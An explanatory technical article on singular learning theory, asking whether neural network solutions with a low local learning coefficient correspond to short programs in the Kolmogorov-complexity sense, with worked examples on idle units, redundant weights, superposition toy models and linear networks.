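# Do degenerate neural network solutions correspond to short programs?

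## What do "degenerate solution" and "short program" mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Many settings of the weights usually fit the examples about equally well but can behave very differently on new inputs, so researchers would like a measure of how simple a trained network is. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over some two decades, measures simplicity geometrically, by how much room the weights have to move before the fit gets worse. Algorithmic information theory measures it by the length of the shortest computer program that does the same job. Several researchers have claimed that a network whose weights have a lot of room to move is carrying out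 a short program. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what one means by "room to move" and "short program".

### Weights, loss and the volume law

A network has d weights, written together as w. Given an input x, it assigns a probability p(y|x,w) to each possible output y. The loss L(w) is the average of −log p(y|x,w) over the distribution that generates the data, and training tries to reduce Lₙ(w), the same average over the n training examples. Data usually contain some randomness that no model can predict, so even the true probabilities usually give a positive loss. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(w) is the amount by which L(w) exceeds that loss, and it measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise.

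A solution is a setting w₀ of the weights at a local minimum of the loss. It is degenerate if there is at least one direction away from w₀ in which the loss stays constant or rises more slowly than quadratically.

To put a number on this, take a small ball around w₀ and measure the volume V(ε) of the weights inside it whose loss exceeds L(w₀) by less than ε. (If the network at w₀ matches the true distribution, that excess is simply D(w).) Then let ε shrink. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the local learning coefficient λ as the exponent in the law that the volume obeys:

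V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, implies that such a law exists for any analytic loss (one that agrees with its Taylor series near every point) and that λ is always rational. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance ε shrinks, so the solution is more degenerate. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the weights takes λ more bits each time ε halves.

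Four cases are small enough to work by hand. Let every weight range from −1 to 1.

With one weight and D = w², the condition D < ε means |w| < √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. The valley for D = w⁴ has a much flatter bottom. The condition becomes |w| < ε^(1/4), the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4.

With two weights and D = w₁², the second weight has no effect. The region of low loss is a strip of area 4√ε around the line w₁ = 0, so λ = 1/2. An ordinary round bowl, D = w₁² + w₂², gives a disc of area πε and λ = 1.

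When D = w₁²w₂², the loss vanishes on both axes, which form a cross. By symmetry, the area where D < ε is four times the area in the unit square where w₁w₂ < √ε. For w₁ below √ε, every value of w₂ qualifies, which contributes √ε. For larger w₁, w₂ must stay under √ε/w₁, and integrating that from √ε to 1 contributes √ε · ½ log(1/ε). The total is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The exponent at the centre of the cross is the same as anywhere else on the arms, and the crossing adds only a logarithmic factor. The weights are therefore still constrained at the centre, even though one can move along either axis from there.

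| D | Share of the weights with D < 10⁻⁴ | Share with D < 10⁻⁸ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 10% | 1% | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² (two weights) | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 5.6% | 0.10% | 1/2 | 2 |

When the loss is a sum of squares of different variables, the coefficient λ is half the number of squares. In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gave the example of ten variables and a sum of eight squares, where λ is 8/2 = 4. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) writes the same rule as λ = ½(N − N_free), where N is the number of weights and N_free is the number of directions in which they can move freely. This is why people often read 2λ as an effective number of parameters. The rule fails if any direction is flatter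 than quadratic. At the minimum of w⁴, the second derivative is zero, so counting curved directions gives 0, but the true λ is 1/4.

λ is also a limit as ε goes to zero, and real networks never get there. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single weight and the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, so the changeover sits near ε = c⁴ (the paper prints c^(1/4), which looks like a slip). With c = 0.1, someone who measures the volume at tolerances well above 10⁻⁴ will see an exponent of 1/4, and someone who measures far below will see 1/2. Only the second is λ in the strict sense. The first may well be the more useful number for a network that has not finished training, and Bushnaq and colleagues propose keeping ε as an explicit setting for that reason.

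### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models. A model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes as the weights change, is positive definite everywhere. Near a solution, the excess loss is then approximately a sum of d squares, one for each weight, and λ = d/2. Linear regression with non-redundant inputs is the standard example. All solutions of a regular model have the same λ, so λ can't be used to distinguish them. Only the constant c, which depends on curvature, differs.

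Models that fail either condition are singular, and neural networks fail both. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change what the network computes. Murfet told Filan that he finds such generic symmetries rather boring, since they follow from the architecture regardless of what the network has learned. The interesting degeneracy varies from one region of weight space to another. In a singular model, λ can fall below d/2 by different amounts at different solutions, so it can provide some information about which solution training has found.

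### Why a Bayesian learner favours low λ

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior φ(w), a probability distribution over weights, and after n examples holds a posterior proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nLₙ(w)). The posterior probability of a small region around w₀ is the integral of that expression over the region, up to a normalising factor that all regions share. Minus the logarithm of the integral is the region's free energy Fₙ, so a low free energy means a high posterior probability. Watanabe's formula gives its size for large n:

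Fₙ = n · Lₙ(w₀) + λ · log n + terms of order log log n

The second term follows from the volume law. The factor exp(−nD(w)) is close to 1 where D(w) is below 1/n and close to 0 where D(w) is much larger. The integral therefore behaves like V(1/n), which is about n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is about λ log n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows that λ log n is also, to leading order, the length of a code for the model.

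Suppose two solutions A and B fit the data equally well, with λ = 3 at A and λ = 5 at B. At n = 1,000, log n is about 6.9, so the second terms are 20.7 and 34.5. The difference is 13.8, so the posterior puts about a million (e^13.8) times as much probability near A as near B. At n = 100, the factor is ten thousand. In general, the factor is n raised to the difference between the two coefficients, even if A and B agree on every example in the data.

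These figures ignore the smaller terms in the formula, which can matter. If the prior and the constant c together favored B by ten thousand to one, the two solutions would be equally probable at n = 100, and B would be more probable before that. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, warn that such lower-order terms may play a significant part when the candidates are programs. A wrong solution can also be more probable than a correct one for a while. If C has λ = 1 and a loss 0.01 higher per example than A's, it gains 2 log n over A from its lower λ and loses 0.01n from its higher loss, so it stays more probable until n reaches roughly 1,460.

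This does not describe how engineers train networks. They use stochastic gradient descent, which takes many small steps to reduce the loss on batches of examples, and nobody has proved that its endpoints are distributed like the posterior. The definition of λ does not depend on whether they are, because λ is a property of the loss around a point, regardless of how that point was reached.

### Estimating λ

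For anything larger than a toy model, no one can compute the volume directly. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by jiggling the weights and recording how much the loss goes up:

λ̂(w₀) = nβ · [ average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀) ], with β = 1/log n

The average runs over weights drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ‖w − w₀‖²). The term with γ keeps the samples near w₀.

A short calculation shows why this works when m = 1 and the sample loss is close to its average. By the volume law, the amount of weight space with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting this by exp(−nβε) gives a gamma distribution for the excess loss with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ.

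Drawing the samples is the hard part. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient steps on small batches of data. They tested the estimates on deep linear networks, which are products of matrices with no nonlinearity between them, with up to 100 million parameters. The true λ is known from theory for those networks, and the estimates were accurate. Nobody knows the true λ for large transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Murfet told Filan that in such models he trusts changes in the estimate more than its absolute level, and this seems the right way to read any estimate of λ for a language model.

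### Kolmogorov complexity

The other half of the claim concerns programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer: a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unbounded tape. A universal Turing machine reads the code of any other Turing machine and simulates it, much as a laptop runs whatever software its owner installs. Fix a universal machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U compute f:

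K_U(f) = min { length of p : U(p, x) = f(x) for every input x }

Parity, the function that is 1 when a string of bits has an odd number of ones, takes a few lines of code at any input length. But hardly any yes-or-no functions on 20-bit strings have a program much shorter than their full table of outputs, which has 2²⁰ entries, or N = 1,048,576 bits. There are 2^N such functions and fewer than 2^(N−10) programs shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one function in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table.

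K depends on the choice of universal machine, but only up to an additive constant. *From SLT to AIT*, an essay that connects singular learning theory with algorithmic information theory, uses the standard argument. A universal machine U can run a program written for another universal machine V by first loading a simulator of V. So K_U(f) ≤ K_V(f) + c, where c is the length of the simulator and does not depend on f. A simulator of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a function that needs a million bits. But for a small function such as parity, the choice of machine can largely determine K, because a universal machine could have parity built in as a single instruction. Calling a particular small function simple therefore means little until the machine is fixed.

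No algorithm can compute K for every f, so researchers use substitutes. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) lists compression, minimum description length and searches with a cutoff. K also puts no limit on a program's running time, whereas a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. *From SLT to AIT* narrows this difference by capping the machine's time and memory.

We can also consider the complexity of the weights themselves, written as a string of bits, as *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) does. This quantity differs from K(f). A short description of the weights, together with code to run the network, is a short program for f. But a short program for f does not guarantee a short description of the weights, because even a very simple function can be implemented by weights that no compressor can shorten.

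### What each number belongs to

Once the machine is fixed, K(f) depends only on the function f, whereas λ depends on the setting of the weights, the model and the data distribution. Changing any of these three can change λ even if the function stays the same.

Suppose a model predicts y = w₁w₂²x with fixed Gaussian noise, but y is actually independent of x. Then D is proportional to w₁²w₂⁴. Near (w₁, w₂) = (0, ½), D grows like w₁², so λ = 1/2. Near (½, 0), D grows like w₂⁴, so λ = 1/4. Both points compute the zero function, so they have the same K(f) even though λ differs.

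λ also depends on how the model is parameterized. The families y = wx and y = w³x contain the same functions, one for each real slope. At w = 0, the first has D proportional to w², which gives λ = 1/2, and the second has D proportional to w⁶, which gives λ = 1/6. Lau and colleagues prove that λ survives any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Cubing does not qualify, because its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero.

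λ also depends on the data. In the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, let both weights be zero, which again gives the true function. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently, D is a sum of two squares and λ = 1. If x₂ is 0 in all the data, w₂ drops out of the loss and λ = 1/2. The weights and the function are the same in both cases, and so is K(f), which depends on the function's values at every input, including inputs that never appear in the data.

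So λ and K are different kinds of quantity, and any link between them has to come from particular features of neural networks or of the problems people train them on. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, an essay by the researcher Joar Skalse, objects that low λ need not go with simple functions. One reply to the essay explains that K measures the information needed to specify a machine outright, while λ measures the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right.

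### The claim and its three readings

Bushnaq and colleagues state the claim most directly, writing that networks with lower coefficients "implement more general algorithms" and generalise better to new data. They cite Watanabe, but the theorems, as Murfet describes them to Filan, relate λ to loss and generalisation error, not to algorithms. Jesse Hoogland's essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* gives a chain of equivalences from complex singularities, through "Fewer Parameters" and "Simpler Functions", to better generalisation. Urdshals and colleagues describe a network that memorises its training data as using a large fraction of its weights, and a network with a general solution as using few. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss talk slides that present the most ambitious version, in which deep learning is a practical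 approximation to Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal but uncomputable method of prediction that averages over all programs and gives short ones more weight. The slides carry a prominent warning that they oversimplify.

These authors are not all asserting the same thing, and the evidence bears differently on each version.

One reading is that if f has a short program, so that K(f) is small, then the weights that compute f have a small λ. Several solutions can compute the same function, so this claim could be about one of them or all of them. The weaker version is that at least one solution for f somewhere in weight space is degenerate, and the much stronger version is that every solution for f is. The two versions are not equivalent, as the model y = w₁w₂²x shows. Proving the weaker version would require turning an arbitrary short program into weights and bounding λ there.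 A simple function that the network can represent only at stiff, isolated solutions would refute it.

The converse reading is that low coefficients mean short programs. It would be the most useful version for interpretability researchers, who could measure λ̂ on a trained model and learn that it runs a simple algorithm before working out which one. This reading fails if some highly degenerate solution computes a complicated function. "Low" also needs a standard of comparison, because a network with a billion weights can have a λ far below half a billion and still far above that of any small network.

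On the last reading, λ and K only need to rank solutions in mostly the same order when we train many networks with a fixed architecture and data distribution. This claim covers only solutions that training reaches, and it allows exceptions. One commenter under Skalse's essay expects a reasonable correlation of this kind in practice, and Skalse agrees that it almost certainly exists for neural networks. K is uncomputable, so any test must use a stand-in, such as whether the network stores its answers one by one or works them out by a rule. The rankings could mostly match even if contrived examples disprove both implications. Loose forms of both implications also wouldn't guarantee a match. For example, even if λ were proven to always lie between K/100 and 100K, a network whose shortest program is 1,000 bits could still have a higher λ than one whose shortest program is 2,000 bits.

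## Why do unused units and redundant weights lower the learning coefficient?

The usual argument that short programs have low learning coefficients starts from the fact that a few units of a large network can compute a simple function. The weights of the other units can then take many values without changing the output. All those values belong to the region of low loss, so the region shrinks slowly as the tolerance ε falls, and λ is small. This argument is mostly right for networks, but it overlooks that keeping a unit unused often constrains some of its weights.

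### The counting argument

Take a solution that matches the true distribution, and suppose it lies on a smooth surface of f dimensions on which D is zero. D is never negative, so it has no slope on the surface. At a small distance s from the surface it is therefore at most Cs² for some constant C, and every setting of the weights within √(ε/C) of the surface has D below ε. These settings form a tube. Each of the d − f directions that lead away from the surface contributes a factor of about √ε to the tube's volume, so V(ε) is at least a constant times ε^((d−f)/2), and

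λ ≤ (d − f)/2

So λ is at most half the number of weights that must stay fixed, or λ ≤ ½(N − N_free). The two sides are equal, as in the last section's rule, if D rises quadratically in every direction away from the surface. At a local minimum with some remaining loss, the same argument works with the excess loss in place of D.

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) turned this count into a theorem in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the loss is not analytic and the volume law does not automatically apply. They therefore bounded the free energy directly. Suppose a small ReLU network generated the data and someone fits a larger one, with enough units in every layer and possibly more layers. Negative weights and biases can switch off the spare units, and the spare layers can pass the signal along unchanged. If the inputs are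 bounded or never negative, the coefficient of log n in the free energy is at most half the number of weights and biases in the small network, however large the fitted network is.

For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights, and one with 1,000 hidden units has 4,001. If the small network generated the data, the large network's λ is at most 6.5, whereas a regular model with 4,001 weights would have λ = 2,000.5.

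The bound gets worse when inputs can be arbitrarily large in any direction. A first-layer ReLU unit with non-zero incoming weights will then fire on some inputs, however negative its bias, so silencing it means setting its outgoing weights to zero. Each spare unit in the first hidden layer adds 0.5 to the bound for each of its outgoing weights that leads to a unit the small network needs. In the example, the 997 spare units add 498.5, raising the bound from 6.5 to 505.

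This theorem concerns the free energy of the whole weight space, which the most degenerate solutions dominate. It implies that a simple function has at least one very degenerate solution, provided that "simple" means "computable by a small network", but it allows for other solutions that use all 1,000 units. Being computable by a small network isn't quite the same as having a short program, since even 13 weights can have values that take a great many digits to write down.

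### What one idle unit costs

A single spare unit has k incoming and m outgoing weights, where m is no longer the multiplicity from the last section.

The simplest case is a ReLU unit that never fires. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, shows that if a unit outputs zero on all the data, and still does so after any small change to the weights, we can delete it before computing λ. Its weights only multiply the volume of the low-loss region by a constant, which doesn't change the exponent λ. In Aoyagi's example, two inputs that are never negative feed two ReLU units, one computing x₁ + x₂ − 2 and the other −x₁ − x₂ − 1. The second expression is always negative, so small changes to that unit's two incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight don't affect the network's output. Only the other unit's four parameters can contribute to λ.

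The idle unit outputs 0 on all the data, but it outputs 1 on the input (−1, −1), which never occurs. Its four weights therefore affect the function the network computes over all inputs, and K(f) as defined earlier depends on them. An idle unit can encode as much arbitrary detail as its weights have digits, and none of it affects λ.

A linear or tanh unit without a bias has no flat region that would make it inactive. Let b be its vector of incoming weights and a its vector of outgoing weights. Near zero, tanh(z) is approximately z, so the unit adds a(b·x) to the output. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and equal variance, and the other units can't cancel this contribution, D behaves like |a|²|b|² when both vectors are close to zero.

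To find λ, we fix b and compute the volume available to a, which must lie in an m-dimensional ball of radius about √ε/|b|. That volume is proportional to ε^(m/2)/|b|^m. We then integrate over b. The share of vectors b with length near r is proportional to r^(k−1), so the integrand is proportional to r^(k−1−m), and its integral is finite at zero when k is larger than m. In that case the total volume scales as ε^(m/2). When k is smaller than m, swapping the roles of a and b gives ε^(k/2). When they are equal, the exponent is k/2 with an extra logarithmic factor, as in the example w₁²w₂² from the last section. The unit therefore adds min(k, m)/2 to λ, whereas counting all its weights would give (k + m)/2.

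If k = 100 and m = 10, an unused unit adds 5 to the learning coefficient, while a unit whose weights are all constrained adds 55. In effect, the unused unit's 10 outgoing weights must stay near zero, but its 100 incoming weights can vary freely.

It also matters how the unit is idle:

| Idle unit | D behaves like | Added to λ | With k = 100, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, never fires | no dependence | 0 | 0 |
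| tanh, a = 0 and b non-zero | \|a\|² | m/2 | 5 |
| tanh, b = 0 and a non-zero | \|b\|² | k/2 | 50 |
| tanh, a = 0 and b = 0 | \|a\|²\|b\|² | min(k, m)/2 | 5 |

The three tanh rows describe the same function, and a program for that function can leave out the unit in all three cases. At n = 1,000, an idle unit that adds 5 to λ adds about 50 bits to the code length λ log n, while a fully used unit adds about 550. A thousand idle units would still add about 50,000 bits to the network's code length, even though a program can leave them out.

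This matters less when comparing solutions within one architecture. If a network has U such units and a solution uses r of them, the count gives 55r + 5(U − r), or 5U + 50r. The term 5U is the same for every solution, so solutions that use fewer units still have lower coefficients. It is when we compare networks of different widths, or want to read a program's length off the value of λ, that the idle units get in the way. (The same count applies to Turing machines, with code that the machine never reads in place of idle units.)

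Several idle units together can cost less than the sum of their separate costs. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derived an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. For a single spare tanh unit with all its weights at zero, it gives the same min(k, m)/2. With two spare units, one input and one output, the units together add

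(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x − ⅓(a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³)x³ + …

to the output. The two parts of the x term can cancel even when none of the four weights is zero, and the x³ term is tiny near zero anyway. So the pair has more freedom than two units that must each fall silent alone.

Kurumadani explains the general bound as allocating a budget of spare incoming weights to constraints on the weights. Each constraint uses as many spare weights as the power of b in the corresponding term, and λ rises by half the number of constraints covered, counting fractions. For tanh with one input and one output, the constraints use 1, 3, 5 and so on, with one constraint at each number. One spare unit covers the first constraint and adds 1/2. Two spare units cover the first constraint and a third of the second, so they add 2/3. Nine spare units cover exactly three constraints and add 3/2, a third of what nine separate units would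 add. These one-input figures agree with exact values from earlier work. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, there is no such reduction at ordinary widths, because 1,000 constraints use only one spare weight each, and beyond those the budget easily covers the constraints that use more.

### Copies and rescaled units

A spare unit can also duplicate a working one. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so we can raise one unit's outgoing weights and lower the other's by the same amount. With k = 100 and m = 10, this frees ten of the two units' 220 directions and leaves 210 pinned, which is 100 more than for a single unit. If the two units' outgoing vectors point in different directions, D rises quadratically in all the pinned directions and the copy adds 50 to λ, compared with 5 for a unit switched off through its outgoing weights.

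The comparison can go the other way when there are few inputs. Suppose there is one input and one output, and the spare tanh unit has an outgoing weight a near zero and an incoming weight that differs by δ from that of the unit it copies. To first order in δ, a small change to the original unit offsets the spare unit's contribution. The remainder is of size aδ², so D behaves like a²δ⁴ and the spare unit adds 1/4 to the learning coefficient. The same unit with both weights at zero adds 1/2. By Kurumadani's bounds, copying adds no more to the coefficient than zeroing for up to nine spare tanh units in this setting, and adds more beyond that.

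Each working ReLU unit can be rescaled as described in the last section, which gives it one free direction and lowers λ by 1/2. In Aoyagi's example, the working unit has four weights, but its contribution depends on only three products (the outgoing weight times each incoming weight and times the bias), so λ is 3/2 instead of 2 when the inputs are spread over the whole positive quadrant.

For a ReLU network with h hidden units, rescaling lowers λ from d/2 to (d − h)/2 for a solution with no other redundancy. All solutions get the same reduction, so it can't be used to rank them. Rescaling a dead unit lowers λ no further, because the unit's weights are already free. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the output unchanged, as does flipping the signs of all of a unit's weights in a tanh network. These changes jump between separate points, so they add no free direction and don't affect λ.

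λ can rank solutions only if it reflects degeneracy that some solutions have and others lack, such as a dead unit, a copied unit or an outgoing vector at zero. Murfet told Filan that "symmetry" is only a first approximation to this kind of degeneracy. A symmetry of the architecture applies everywhere in weight space, but a dead unit's weights are free only while the unit stays dead.

### Networks that a smaller one can replace

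In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts (2023) worked out which weight settings compute the same function in a tanh network with one hidden layer. With one input and one output, the network computes a sum of terms a·tanh(bx + c), one for each hidden unit, plus an output bias. The paper starts from Héctor Sussmann's 1992 result that a network with fewer units can compute exactly the same function if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

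- Some unit has a = 0, so it contributes nothing.
- Some unit has b = 0, so it contributes a constant that the output bias can absorb.
- Two units have the same b and the same c, so one unit can do the work of both.
- Two units have opposite b and opposite c. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), they also merge into one.

If none of these conditions holds, the equivalent settings are isolated points that differ only by swaps and sign flips. With 10 hidden units there are 10! · 2¹⁰ of them, or about 3.7 billion. If any condition holds, the equivalent settings form one connected set, because an idle unit can take over a working unit's role. We can copy the working unit's incoming weight and bias into the idle unit, shift the outgoing weight across, and then clear the original, without changing the output. When half the units are enough to compute the function, Farrugia-Roberts proves that a path of at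 most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings.

The counting argument gives a bound on λ. Suppose a network has 100 hidden units but 10 are enough. The ten working units and the output bias have 31 weights, all of which we count as pinned. Each of the other 90 units can have a = 0 with b and c free, which pins one weight out of three. So 121 of the 301 weights are pinned, and λ is at most half that number, 60.5. If the function needed all 100 units, and D rose quadratically in every direction, λ would be 150.5.

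Such exactly replaceable networks occupy zero volume in weight space, and training will rarely land precisely on one. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, therefore also studied networks that are close to replaceable. An algorithm can find the smallest exact replacement by sorting the units by incoming weight and bias, merging the matches, and deleting whatever contributes nothing. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of units. Deciding whether moving every weight by at most some fixed amount could produce a network that needs only r units is harder. Farrugia-Roberts proves that this problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

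The difficulty comes from merging units. Each unit corresponds to a point (b, c) in the plane. Units can merge after a small move if one small square covers their points, so the problem is to decide whether r squares of a given size can cover all the points. The proof arranges the points so that r squares are enough only if a given logical formula has a solution.

This is a worst-case result about contrived networks, and Farrugia-Roberts warns against making too much of it. Clustering data into k groups is also NP-complete, yet a simple algorithm often does it well. A greedy method gives an upper bound on the number of units needed by the simplest nearby network, so a low bound shows that a network needing few units really is nearby. But even a method that found every such case would miss some simplicity, because two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different weights.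 A much smaller network may therefore approximate a trained network whose weights aren't close to those of any network that a smaller one could replace exactly.

Being near a replaceable network isn't enough to lower λ in the strict sense, either. Suppose the best fit uses all 100 units, but ten units would fit almost as well. When ε is small enough, the loss may rise quadratically in every direction, making λ 150.5, even though the volume at larger ε behaves as if most of the units were idle. The same problem arises with the loss c²w² + w⁴, and it is probably normal in trained networks.

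### Five or six corners

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) checked the count in a network small enough to work out by hand. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to restore them. It uses the same matrix W, with two rows and six columns, for both steps. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + bias), so it has 12 weights and six biases. Each example has one non-zero input, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each input has its own column of W, which we can picture as an arrow in the plane. Six arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so the inputs have to share the space, which researchers call superposition.

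Chen and colleagues found that the important solutions form regular polygons. In the 6-gon, the six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon. In the 5-gon, five point to the corners of a pentagon, and the sixth input gets a negative bias and a short or zero-length arrow, so the network always outputs zero for it. The solution they call 5+ also has a pentagon, but it sets the sixth bias to 1/12, the average value of that input, so the network always outputs that average for it.

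| Solution | Free directions out of 18 | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5+ | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

All three solutions have one free direction, because rotating all the arrows together changes nothing. In the 6-gon the other 17 directions are fixed, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and the sixth bias can also move, which leaves 14 fixed directions, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The 6-gon fixes these three numbers, which raises λ by 3/2. The 5+ solution fixes them too, since its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and its sixth arrow exactly zero. Half the number of fixed directions is the exact value of λ here, not just an upper bound, because the excess loss is a sum of squares in those directions.

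The values also predict when a Bayesian learner should switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. The 6-gon has a loss 0.02055 lower per example, but its λ is 1.5 higher and its weights are larger, which the prior penalises by a further 2.75. The free energies are equal when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

which gives n ≈ 601. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, they saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples. Without the prior's penalty the prediction would have been about 445, so the smaller terms in the free energy make a real difference even in this tiny model. Gradient descent behaved somewhat differently. In the training runs that changed from one solution to another, the estimated λ rose as the loss fell, and some runs went from the 5-gon to 5+, but Chen and colleagues never saw one go from the 5-gon to the 6-gon.

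It is doubtful that a polygon with more corners needs a longer program, although Chen and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that such a polygon is more complex. Their claim seems right if complexity means the number of inputs that the network represents. But a program for the 6-gon can treat all six inputs by the same rule, while a program for the 5-gon needs an exception for the sixth. The difference is a few bits at most, and for functions this small it depends on the choice of universal machine. Still, the example shows a limit of the counting argument. Each pinned weight adds 1/2 to λ, even if its value follows from the same rule as the others, whereas a program has to specify only the arbitrary values.

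## How do low rank and modular structure create degeneracy?

A network can have degenerate solutions even when all its units are in use. The units may carry fewer independent signals than there are units, or the network may consist of parts that barely affect each other. For linear networks, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much having fewer independent signals lowers λ. The argument that separate parts create degeneracy is rougher, but linear networks are useful for checking it too.

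### The exact answer for linear networks

A two-layer linear network with M inputs, H hidden units, N outputs and no biases computes y = BAx, where A and B are the weight matrices of the first and second layers. The rank of BA is the number of independent signals that pass from input to output. A rank-2 map, for example, reduces its input to two numbers and computes every output from them.

Statisticians call this model reduced rank regression. As Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, recount, Aoyagi and Watanabe derived its learning coefficients in 2005. Aoyagi later extended the result to linear networks of any depth. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, the inputs vary in every direction and the true map has rank r. Write p = M − r, q = H − r and s = N − r for what is left of each layer after r signals have taken their share. If none of these three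 numbers exceeds the sum of the other two, then

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + [2(pq + ps + qs) − p² − q² − s²]/8

with an extra 1/8 if p + q + s is odd. If one number does exceed the sum of the other two, the second term is half the product of those two.

The first term is half the count of numbers that specify a rank-r map. The second is the cost of silence. After a change of coordinates, the network consists of r working channels and a smaller network, with p inputs, q hidden units and s outputs, that has to output zero. With 10 units in every layer, the formula becomes

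λ = r(20 − r)/2 + 3(10 − r)²/8

again with an extra 1/8 when r is odd. This gives 37.5 for the zero map, 42 for a rank-2 map and 50 for a full-rank map. A regular model with the same 200 weights would have λ = 100.

The zero map has a positive λ, even though it takes no numbers to specify. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) explains why by showing that λ in a linear network is half the number of independent constraints that the weights must satisfy to give the right product. For the zero map, we can count the constraints by hand. If A has rank t, it satisfies (10 − t)² constraints, and the hidden activations span t dimensions. B must send each of those dimensions to zero, which takes another 10 constraints per dimension. The total, (10 − t)² + 10t, is 100 when t is 0 or 10, and it reaches its minimum of 75 at t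 = 5. So the most degenerate way to output zero is for A to write to half of the hidden dimensions and for B to read only from the other half. The ten hidden units then add 37.5 to λ in total, compared with 50 if each were idle and added 5, as in the last section.

Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the formula gives the lowest λ of any solution for the map. Other solutions can have a higher λ. For instance, if A is zero and B is invertible, the network still computes the zero map, but λ is 50.

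### Width, depth and rank

The advantage of low rank depends heavily on the shape of the network:

| Rank r | Half of r(20 − r) | λ with 10 hidden units | λ with 20 hidden units | λ with nine hidden layers of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 42 | 50 | 36 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With 20 hidden units, λ is the same for every map. The first layer has more units than it needs, so A can take almost any value and the hidden activations will still span 10 dimensions. Fitting the map fixes B's 10 outputs for each of those dimensions, which takes 10 × 10 = 100 constraints. The number is the same whether or not those outputs are zero, so in a network of this shape, the λ log n term does not lead a Bayesian learner to prefer a low-rank map.

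Depth has the opposite effect if the layers stay narrow. With ten weight matrices instead of two, λ for the zero map falls to 27.5, because the network can remove the signal gradually over many layers. By Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula, adding more such layers leaves λ at 27.5. A full-rank map has λ = 50 at every depth, because none of its signal has to be removed.

In narrow linear networks, λ rises with rank, but it equals half the count of numbers in the map only at full rank. A map with higher rank and higher λ can still have a shorter program. The identity map, which copies each input to the matching output, has rank 10 and λ = 50, and its program is about one line long. In the same network, a rank-2 map with arbitrary entries has λ = 42, but its program has to list 36 numbers, or 576 bits at 16 bits each.

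### Behavioural loss

In the linear example the network matches its target exactly, but a trained network usually doesn't. This causes two problems when we use λ to study what the network computes. First, the network may not be at a local minimum, in which case λ is undefined. Second, many different functions may have the same average loss, in which case λ doesn't distinguish parameter changes that preserve the function from those that change it but leave the loss the same.

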